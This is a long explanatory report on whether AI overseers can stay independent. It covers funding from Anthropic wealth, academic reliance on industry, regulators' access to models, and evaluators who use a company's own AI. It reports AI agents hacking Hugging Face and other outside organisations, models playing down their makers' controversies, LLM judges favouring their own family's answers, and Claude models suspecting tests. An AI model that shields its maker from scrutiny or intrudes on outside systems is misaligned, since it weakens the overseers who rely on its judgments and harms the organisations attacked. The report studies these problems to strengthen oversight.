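Before Anthropic went public, its employees' wealth was mostly in shares they could not easily sell. Their first chance to sell came in February 2026, when the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, which will eventually let its staff and founders sell or donate far more.

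Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. In March, Transformer valued that pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion and the assumption that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, which works out to about 1.4% of the company each. At the November offering price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion. It roughly tripled while the company's value roughly quadrupled, partly because the March estimate was based on larger stakes.

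Almost none of this money has reached a charity. Canelakes describes the position on November 23, partly using estimates by TechCrunch:

| Source | Value | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, and the founders can't sell some of their shares for up to a year |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
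| Company match for employees' pledges | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Paid in shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has put the shares into the fund, which it owns, but has announced no timetable for distributing them |
| Gift for Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million | Anthropic has made the commitment, and the first $500,000 has gone to local groups |

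The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain of these sums. Anthropic describes them in its stock market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Every $10 change in the share price changes the pledges' value by about $13.5 billion.

Founders who keep their promise may still have influence over Anthropic. Sataua explains that the seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. A founder who gives away 98% of their stock can still help decide how to cast those votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. An evaluator could therefore receive money from a founder who has little financial interest left in Anthropic but still helps run it.

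The company match makes it harder to separate personal donations from corporate ones. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share from a newer employee. If a longer-serving engineer gave an evaluator $1 million and the match went to the same place, the evaluator would receive $4 million, three-quarters of it from Anthropic. An evaluator that accepts employees' donations but refuses corporate money would need a rule for matched donations.

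Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Most of that money will probably go to causes other than AI watchdogs and researchers. Global health and animal welfare groups are hoping for a large share.

Even a small fraction of the estimated $23 billion in employees' pledges would greatly expand AI oversight. One percent is $230 million. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. At that rate, $230 million would fund 46 such lines of work for a year.

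Anthropic's revised scaling policy called for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Before the listing, Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers. If those donations count as a financial interest, they could leave Anthropic with fewer eligible reviewers.

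### Whether donors favor congenial critics

Suppose one nonprofit designs tests that Anthropic can use before a release, and another campaigns for Anthropic to stop training larger models. An Anthropic employee may sincerely think the first does more good and donate to it. If thousands of employees made the same choice, the second group could end up with very little money, even if nobody wanted to protect the company.

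According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock, while groups whose evaluations support the company's safety policy could be well funded. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal doesn't establish that motive, since Coefficient may simply think her campaign won't work. But a funder that controls much of the money can leave an approach without funding just by misjudging it.

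Changes in donors' wealth are probably a minor source of pressure on evaluators. For example, if an evaluator gets 40% of its income from Anthropic employees and its report lowers the company's share price by 5%, a matching 5% fall in their donations would reduce its income by 2%. The evaluator would lose far more if donors stopped giving because they thought the report was unfair.

One reply is that AI company employees don't think alike. Pho and Waldron found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (2026) that OpenAI employees' political donations went against their boss's side. This is good evidence that people don't always donate in their employer's interest. It is weaker evidence that donors hold a range of views, because the OpenAI employees' politics matched those of Anthropic, a rival company.

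Some critics have spoken out despite the prospect of donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement against the company. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI "reckless". An organization anxious to attract those donations would have been unlikely to choose that day, though the center may never have expected much from the employees.

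Some people worry instead that these donors pay for too much criticism. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. OpenAI made a similar complaint about Tarbell's funding. A watchdog with many donors from Anthropic could be too gentle on Anthropic and too harsh on OpenAI, and its reports might then look balanced on average. To detect this bias, someone would have to compare its treatment of the two companies with that of a watchdog whose donors have no ties to either.

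Refusing industry-linked money can also make it harder for evaluators to hire. METR competes with AI companies for staff and has said that fundraising limits its hiring because those companies pay so much. If an evaluator turns down $1 million and can't replace it, several researchers may go to work for the companies instead of examining them.

METR's refusal seems right for an organization that judges particular companies and has other donors. The choice is harder for a small group that studies, for example, how AI affects schools. It may rarely write about Anthropic, and it might not exist without a donation from an Anthropic employee. Such a donation probably does more good than harm if the group discloses it and could survive without it.

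### Industry money and computing at universities

University researchers often have salaries that don't depend on AI companies, but they still need money for students and computing. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined faculty funding at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

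Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics. Both industries could use grants to improve their public image, influence which questions researchers studied and find sympathetic experts. A company can benefit without changing a professor's mind. If it gives ten professors small grants and learns that two of them oppose regulation, it can invite those two to conferences and recommend them to legislators.

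The count covers four elite universities with unusually close ties to the industry, so the share elsewhere could be much lower. A small fellowship also counts the same as a large research grant, though a professor who received one student fellowship from Google ten years ago has little reason to fear the company now.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped organize protests there, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that researchers' need for computing power and data makes them more dependent on tech companies than grants do. Modern AI research needs both in quantities that few universities can afford, so a professor might rely on a company for computing credits, a student's internship or a co-author who can run the experiment. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when US military funding shaped which kinds of science flourished.

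Later counts support Whittaker's point about resources. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies also built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023.

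These figures show who has the resources for AI research, but they don't show that academics protect the companies. Many joint papers aim to make models faster or more accurate and have no bearing on a company's conduct. A better test would compare differently funded studies of the same question about a model, as Oostrom did with drug trials.

Computing costs may have their greatest effect on which studies academics attempt. A team with $20,000 can test whether a chatbot gives biased answers, but it can't train a large model twice to find out whether a change in the training data caused the bias. If a company offers to pay for the second study, the team can accept and learn much more, or stay independent and keep studying what it can afford.

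## What regulators and public AI institutes need from AI companies

Taxpayers fund regulators, so an AI company can't punish one by ending a grant. But regulators still need other things from the companies.

Regulators and public AI institutes often learn what happens inside a company only when the company tells them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Regulators also need access to unreleased models, which only the developer can give them. They need staff who understand those models, but the companies want to hire the same people.

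Finally, a regulator needs politicians to back it when a company objects to its work. A minister who is trying to persuade the same company to open an office in London may not support the regulator firmly.

### A test under a voluntary agreement

The main public AI tester in the United States is a small center in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it has renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

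A test of a new Microsoft model would go roughly like this:

1. Microsoft gives the center the model before the public can use it. It may supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Otherwise, testers who ask for help with a cyberattack might learn only that the model refuses, and not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.
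2. The center does the work that the agreement allows, which includes evaluations before release, further assessment afterward and targeted research on the model's capabilities and security.
3. Microsoft decides whether to release the model, whatever the center found.
4. If Microsoft doesn't want to repeat the exercise, it can keep its next model to itself.

The public learns little about the rules for such tests. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to release key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

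Companies may cooperate partly to avoid stricter oversight. The center announced its May agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### How Britain lost access for 17 days

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models under voluntary arrangements since 2023. In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already received recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

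Later that September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

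AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It had no legal power to demand the models in the meantime. Some outside reviewers have had less than 17 days with a model before its release.

The White House's request showed that AISI's access depended on the American government as well as on the companies. The request doesn't look like punishment for a critical finding, since it covered new models that AISI had not yet tested.

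*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee, whose chair later wrote to Anthropic about METR's redactions, also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. A developer can release a model it thinks is safe even if AISI thinks it's too dangerous.

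In October the British government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause would apply to companies anywhere in the world. But most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, so Britain might struggle to make them comply.

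### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has legal powers over companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has been able to enforce the AI Act against them since August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists its main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
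- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary.
- Under Article 93, it can order a company to fix a problem.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a company.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to its spokesman, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

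The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach before then was "very cooperative".

The EU AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If AISI had found the documents insufficient, it could only have asked the companies again.

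Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the agents were in testing, while the act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market.

The AI Office also has few people to do the technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That's about the size of METR, and the unit may have to examine models from many companies. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. A tip from an engineer could help the office work out what to ask for, a problem its legal powers don't solve.

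### The FTC's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel AI companies to provide evidence, but it mainly looks at whether they have deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. It began investigating the industry in summer 2026. In October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

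Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC's subpoenas to AI companies each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

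If a company told customers that a safeguard had passed its tests, but internal emails showed that it had failed, FTC lawyers could obtain the emails and question an executive about them. If the safeguard had passed, the lawyers would need technical experts to judge whether the tests were any good. The reported demands cover documents and testimony, not access to a model. The FTC could ask the Commerce Department's center for help, but the center gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements.

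The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organizations. If those organizations include evaluators, the agency might obtain findings that companies kept out of public reports.

An agency that needs political support may treat a company too harshly as well as too leniently. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded testimony from the company on the day it pitched its shares to them. OpenAI also received a subpoena, so these facts are weak evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out.

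The center that tests models is also close to the White House. In November its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### Pay, job changes and contractors

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has brought many skilled people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Keeping them may be harder. Suppose AISI spends two years training an engineer on a salary of £90,000, and an AI company then hires them for £300,000. The company gets someone who knows how AISI tests models, and AISI has to train a replacement. This reduces AISI's capacity even if the engineer was never lenient with any company.

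The prospect of such a job could also affect how the engineer tests models. Someone who hopes to work for Anthropic might avoid annoying the company, or might try to impress it by finding problems its own staff missed. If an overseer hires a former OpenAI engineer, that person may know which records to ask for, but may also have friends at the company or still own its shares.

Politicians move to AI companies as well. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made that were specific to Anthropic rather than to the whole industry. That is some evidence against a bargain, but it doesn't show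 whether today's ministers hope for similar jobs. Britain has also agreed with Anthropic to explore how AI could transform public services, so the government wants the company's help with those services as well as models to test.

Regulators can hire outside experts for the skills they lack. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and METR already has a contract with the AI Office.

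But contractors may themselves depend on AI companies. If the companies stopped giving METR access and free tokens, METR would gradually become less useful to the AI Office, even though nobody had refused the office anything. The office could reduce this problem by using its legal powers to get contractors the access they need.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

An institute with skilled staff may still have to run its tests on somebody else's computers. Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues examined such arrangements in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026). They searched public documents for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025 and found 12 that met their criteria.

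For each project, they recorded who had authority over two things:

- Design covers who chose the harms, tasks and measures, and who led the analysis.
- Infrastructure covers who controlled the computing, data, funding and access to models.

A charitable grant counted as the project's own resource because the funder couldn't take it back at will during the funded period. Free credits from a technology company counted as partial control at most. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

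| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint test, a study of medical chatbots, a study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test, not assessed in the others |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
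| Africans | Shared | InkubaLM | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| Africans | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark, a review of AI in universities | Limited to critique and analysis |

In Uhura, for example, the researchers controlled the design of the evaluation but not the infrastructure. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two sets of test questions into six languages, used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the results independently. OpenAI provided free credits. But Masakhane could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access.

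Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, had more freedom because it paid for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. No technology company could stop it from continuing, but it has to find more money when the grant ends.

In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries mainly lacked expertise and a say in the evaluation, rather than computing power. They supplied scans, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card.

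Adan and colleagues' main finding is that projects with control over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. As they acknowledge, this follows partly from their definitions. They defined "partial" independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that somebody else could withdraw, so a project in that position couldn't have scored "high", whatever happened in practice. They also didn't measure whether the dependent projects were more lenient toward the companies they tested.

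Some of the coding is debatable too. InkubaLM, which used free credits from Microsoft, was coded as having partial control over its infrastructure, while AfroBench, which used credits from Google and OpenAI, was coded as having none. Coding them the same way wouldn't have changed either project's independence score.

Adan and colleagues then checked whether richer countries face similar divisions. They compiled 29 records of what individual institutes did in three joint tests by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests. In the test of AI agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform.

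The EU AI Office was in the opposite position. It ran tests in the same exercise but contributed no new tasks or methods to any of the three. It gained the power to evaluate companies' models a year later.

Kenya's limited control over the scoring may have affected its accuracy. In the test of AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. The scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili.

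These institutes depended more on each other than on AI companies. The first joint test used one of Meta's Llama models, and the multilingual test used models from Mistral and Google. All the models were open-weight, so the institutes didn't need a company to give them access.

The records have large gaps. Seven of the 29 don't show what the institute did, because the report on the first joint test names only its three leaders. Other institutes may have run models without the reports mentioning it. Canada might also have preferred to translate and analyze results while others ran the models, but documents alone can't show whether it did. The twelve African projects aren't a representative sample, and the private terms of their agreements with technology companies are unknown. Two of the joint tests are also among the twelve projects, so the joint tests don't independently confirm the African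 results.

Shared tools can help with part of the problem. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and several other national institutes use it. These institutes still need computing power, and they can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates or they have a legal right to test it.

### Whether cooperation should come first

People who favor voluntary testing argue that regulators need to learn from the companies before they can use legal powers well. An official who has never tested an AI agent might demand every safety document and not know which of the thousands of pages matter, while one who has watched agents misbehave could ask for the monitoring logs from a particular week.

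The AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on three years of testing models with the industry when it advises developers on safer practices. It warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Narayan has similarly said that the institute helps government "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact", according to Computer Weekly.

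Companies may also be more open with an institute that can't fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that AISI shouldn't become a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

But officials can also learn from models and documents that a company has to hand over, including ones it would rather keep private. AISI's good relations with the industry didn't protect its access in September. A legal basis needn't end cooperation either. The British government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

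The argument is therefore a better reason to start with voluntary testing than to rely on it indefinitely. After three years, AISI knows a lot about testing frontier models but still has no right to access new ones.

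## Using a company's AI to examine that company

When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it used free tokens from Anthropic to help analyze the company's data.

An overseer that uses a company's AI to examine that company takes three risks: the company could withdraw or change the tool, it could see sensitive work, and the model might err in the company's favor. An auditor using Excel to examine Microsoft would face the first two risks, since Microsoft could withdraw Excel or read a file stored on its servers, but not the third, because Excel adds up Microsoft's accounts the same way as everyone else's.

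### What overseers use AI for

*Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet-like tool that the newspaper built. A reporter uploads material such as police records or recordings of council meetings, then chooses a task such as extracting quotes or translating. The tool puts the results in a new column, labeled as AI-generated so that the reporter knows to verify them.

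The *New York Times* has used AI to investigate AI companies. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, its reporters mapped themes across more than 3,000 pages of ChatGPT transcripts for a story about chatbots and delusions. They also ran two image-recognition models on 525,000 images to show how Elon Musk's Grok chatbot was flooding X with sexualized pictures of women.

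The *New York Times*' description of the ChatGPT project doesn't name the model that read the transcripts. It could have been OpenAI's, since the *Times* let staff use OpenAI's API if the newspaper's lawyers approved, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools*. The *Times* was suing OpenAI at the time. Its journalists check every finding against the original documents before publishing it, which catches false leads but not damaging passages the model didn't flag.

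Evaluators use models to grade other models because human graders are slow and expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $77.81 for AI scoring, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scoring.

A government agency has a conflict of interest if it supervises the company whose AI it uses. A tax office that summarizes returns with ChatGPT doesn't have this conflict, because it isn't examining OpenAI. The FTC is examining OpenAI, so if its lawyers used an OpenAI model to sort documents they had subpoenaed from the company, OpenAI would be supplying both the evidence and the tool for searching it.

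### How much newsrooms rely on outside models

The media scholar Simon interviewed 121 news workers at 33 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany between June 2021 and December 2022. Every publisher relied on large technology companies for AI in some way. Some used the companies' products directly, such as Amazon's software for reading scanned documents, and nearly all needed their cloud services to store data or run AI.

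The main reason for using the companies' tools was cost. A developer at a British outlet said that a few people working on a tool for a year could cost hundreds of thousands, while Google might charge a fraction of that for the same thing. About a quarter of the interviewees saw the companies as ordinary service providers and weren't worried. Most of the others were uneasy, partly because they couldn't see how the tools worked.

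Simon chose publishers that already used AI and sought out people who worked with it, so the study doesn't show how common this reliance was. Most of the interviews also took place before ChatGPT came out.

The Reuters Institute's broader survey, *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, covered 1,004 British journalists in late 2024. Fifty-seven percent said their main outlet used only AI tools made by other companies, 34% said it used a mix, and 9% said it used only its own. More than a fifth of the journalists used AI for story research at least once a month.

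Even the 9% may overstate newsrooms' independence, because a tool built in-house can run on someone else's model. Cheatsheet does, although reporters can choose the model, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*. Independent newsrooms rely more on outside tools than conglomerate-owned newsrooms do, according to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI threat, new RISJ research reveals*.

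Some publishers get both money and tools from the same AI company. *Le Monde* licenses its articles to OpenAI and, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*, has put its translation style guide into ChatGPT models to publish faster. If the partnership ended, the paper could lose income and have to rebuild part of its translation process.

### What the supplier can change or see

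A supplier can disrupt an investigation by updating the model, even if it doesn't withdraw the tool. If the update comes halfway through a search of 100,000 emails, the new version may judge the second half more strictly or loosely than the old one judged the first. The reporter can rerun the whole search, but only if they notice the change. One of Simon's interviewees, who led research and development at a British outlet, doubted that the outlet had the resources to keep checking a tool after signing up for it.

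The supplier may also see what the overseer is working on. A reporter who uploads leaked OpenAI documents to an OpenAI model sends them to the company's servers. A contract can forbid OpenAI's staff from looking at them, but the reporter can't easily check whether they comply. The *Times* has told its staff not to enter confidential information about sources into AI tools, according to TechCrunch. The same caution makes sense for an agency with a whistleblower's documents or an evaluator whose test questions must stay secret.

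Van Drunen points out that an outside company's AI can shape decisions in a newsroom while the newspaper keeps the same owners, editors and sources of income. Laws that protect the press mostly concern owners, editors and access to audiences, so they largely miss this kind of influence.

### Do models go easy on their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down their makers' controversies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models answered 25 kinds of request, such as to say whether the story was correct or what it implied about the chief executive. Other AI models scored how favorable each answer was.

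Finke and Casper accounted for the fact that some stories are more damaging than others and some models give more favorable responses about every company. They looked for additional favorability that appeared only when a company's model discussed that company. On their scale, 0 means no favoritism and 1 means the most possible.

| Company | Favoritism toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
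| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The AI graders scored answers from 1 to 5, so xAI's favoritism amounts to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.15. A reader would struggle to notice a difference of 0.15 points in one answer, but it could still affect which of 10,000 documents a reporter reads first.

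At each of the four companies whose models showed favoritism, the newest model showed the least. Either the problem is shrinking or newer models are better at recognizing a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included suspicions that the user was testing the model with a fabricated article, and these suspicions may have made the answers more dismissive of bad news about Anthropic. The experiment can't show whether any company trained its models to protect it, because a model could also pick up favoritism from other sources, such as employees' writing about their own products.

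In another experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, while mentioning a possible investment in a particular company. Three Claude models gave lower odds when the investment was in Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini gave slightly higher odds of a crash when the investment was in Google. Anthropic's models favored their maker in both experiments, while OpenAI's did so only when discussing controversies.

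### Do AI judges favor their own answers?

A model may rank its own answer first because it is biased or because its answer is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Self-preference was the average rank from the other seven judges minus the rank from the answer's author. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author put it third, the self-preference was two places.

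All eight models favored their own answers when judging, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so they were probably responding to the style or content of the answers.

An evaluator is more likely to grade a model with another model from the same company than with the model itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open-weight models and never having a judge grade its own answers. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for human ratings of quality. Much of it was associated with how predictable the judge found the text,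 and models tend to find text from their own family predictable.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found little or no self-preference when it reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models often preferred AI-written text, but they chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the difference from Awuni's result. However, the task was also different, since the models chose between a person's text and a model's rather than between two models' answers.

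Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for earlier findings that models prefer their own answers. A model that gets a math problem wrong may also be bad at telling which of two solutions is right. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often still chose the wrong one. This difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reruns of four earlier studies.

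Two safety benchmarks also disagree about whether AI judges favor models from their own family. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favor its own family, but it scored all models leniently. After correcting for this leniency, the analysis found no material self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, made a similar correction and still found that judges were somewhat less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable.

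Whether an AI evaluator favors another model or shares its mistaken belief may not matter much to an overseer, because the evaluator misses the error either way. For example, if two Claude models both wrongly believe that a drug is safe for children, one can recommend it and the other can approve the recommendation.

### Grading the same answers three ways

Take an evaluator who has 1,000 transcripts from a new Claude model and wants to know how often it deceives users. The evaluator grades them with an older Claude model, then repeats the grading with a GPT model. In this invented example, the results are:

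| | GPT calls it deceptive | GPT calls it honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude calls it deceptive | 50 | 10 |
| Claude calls it honest | 50 | 890 |

Claude flags deception in 6% of the transcripts and GPT flags it in 10%. The gap alone doesn't show that Claude is biased toward a related model, because GPT may be too strict or biased against a competitor's model.

Human experts then read the 60 transcripts on which the graders disagree, without knowing which grader flagged each one. They find deception in 35 of the 50 that only GPT flagged and in 2 of the 10 that only Claude flagged, so the Claude grader missed 35 cases and the GPT grader missed 2. This is a good reason not to rely on the Claude grader here, but it doesn't prove favoritism, because Claude may miss just as much deception by other companies' models.

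To find out, the evaluator has to run the same comparison on transcripts from a GPT model. If Claude misses about as many cases there, it is a lenient grader. If it misses only five, family bias becomes more likely. The new Claude model's lies might also be harder to spot, so the evaluator should check whether a third company's grader misses them too.

The graders can also agree and both be wrong, so the experts should read some of the 890 transcripts that both called honest. If they read 200 and find deception in four, there are probably about 18 cases among the 890. The *Times* checks AI-written summaries in a similar way. Software scores all of them, and editors review a random sample.

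Human ratings aren't fully reliable either. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers independently compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 266. The evaluator should therefore have at least two people read each disputed transcript and report how often the readers disagree.

### Switching suppliers or running a model locally

Using several suppliers protects against losing one and makes bias easier to detect. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers use AI from more than one company, or none, on politically charged subjects. But sending a confidential file to three companies instead of one gives two more companies a chance to see it.

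Switching providers can also be difficult. A data manager at one publisher compared changing cloud systems to moving a whole factory without stopping production. Replacing a synthetic voice may be easier. An executive at another publisher told Simon that if Amazon's voice stopped suiting the publisher, it could use Google's or Microsoft's instead.

An overseer can avoid the supplier by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Nobody can then withdraw or change the model, and its maker never sees the documents. Awuni and colleagues ran all their judges this way, using compressed versions of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

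The main disadvantage of local models is that they are less capable. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, the judges ranked the two Qwen models last on average, well behind the other six. A newsroom also has to buy or rent the hardware and employ somebody who can maintain it. A small newsroom might sensibly use a local model only for leaked documents and a commercial one for public records.

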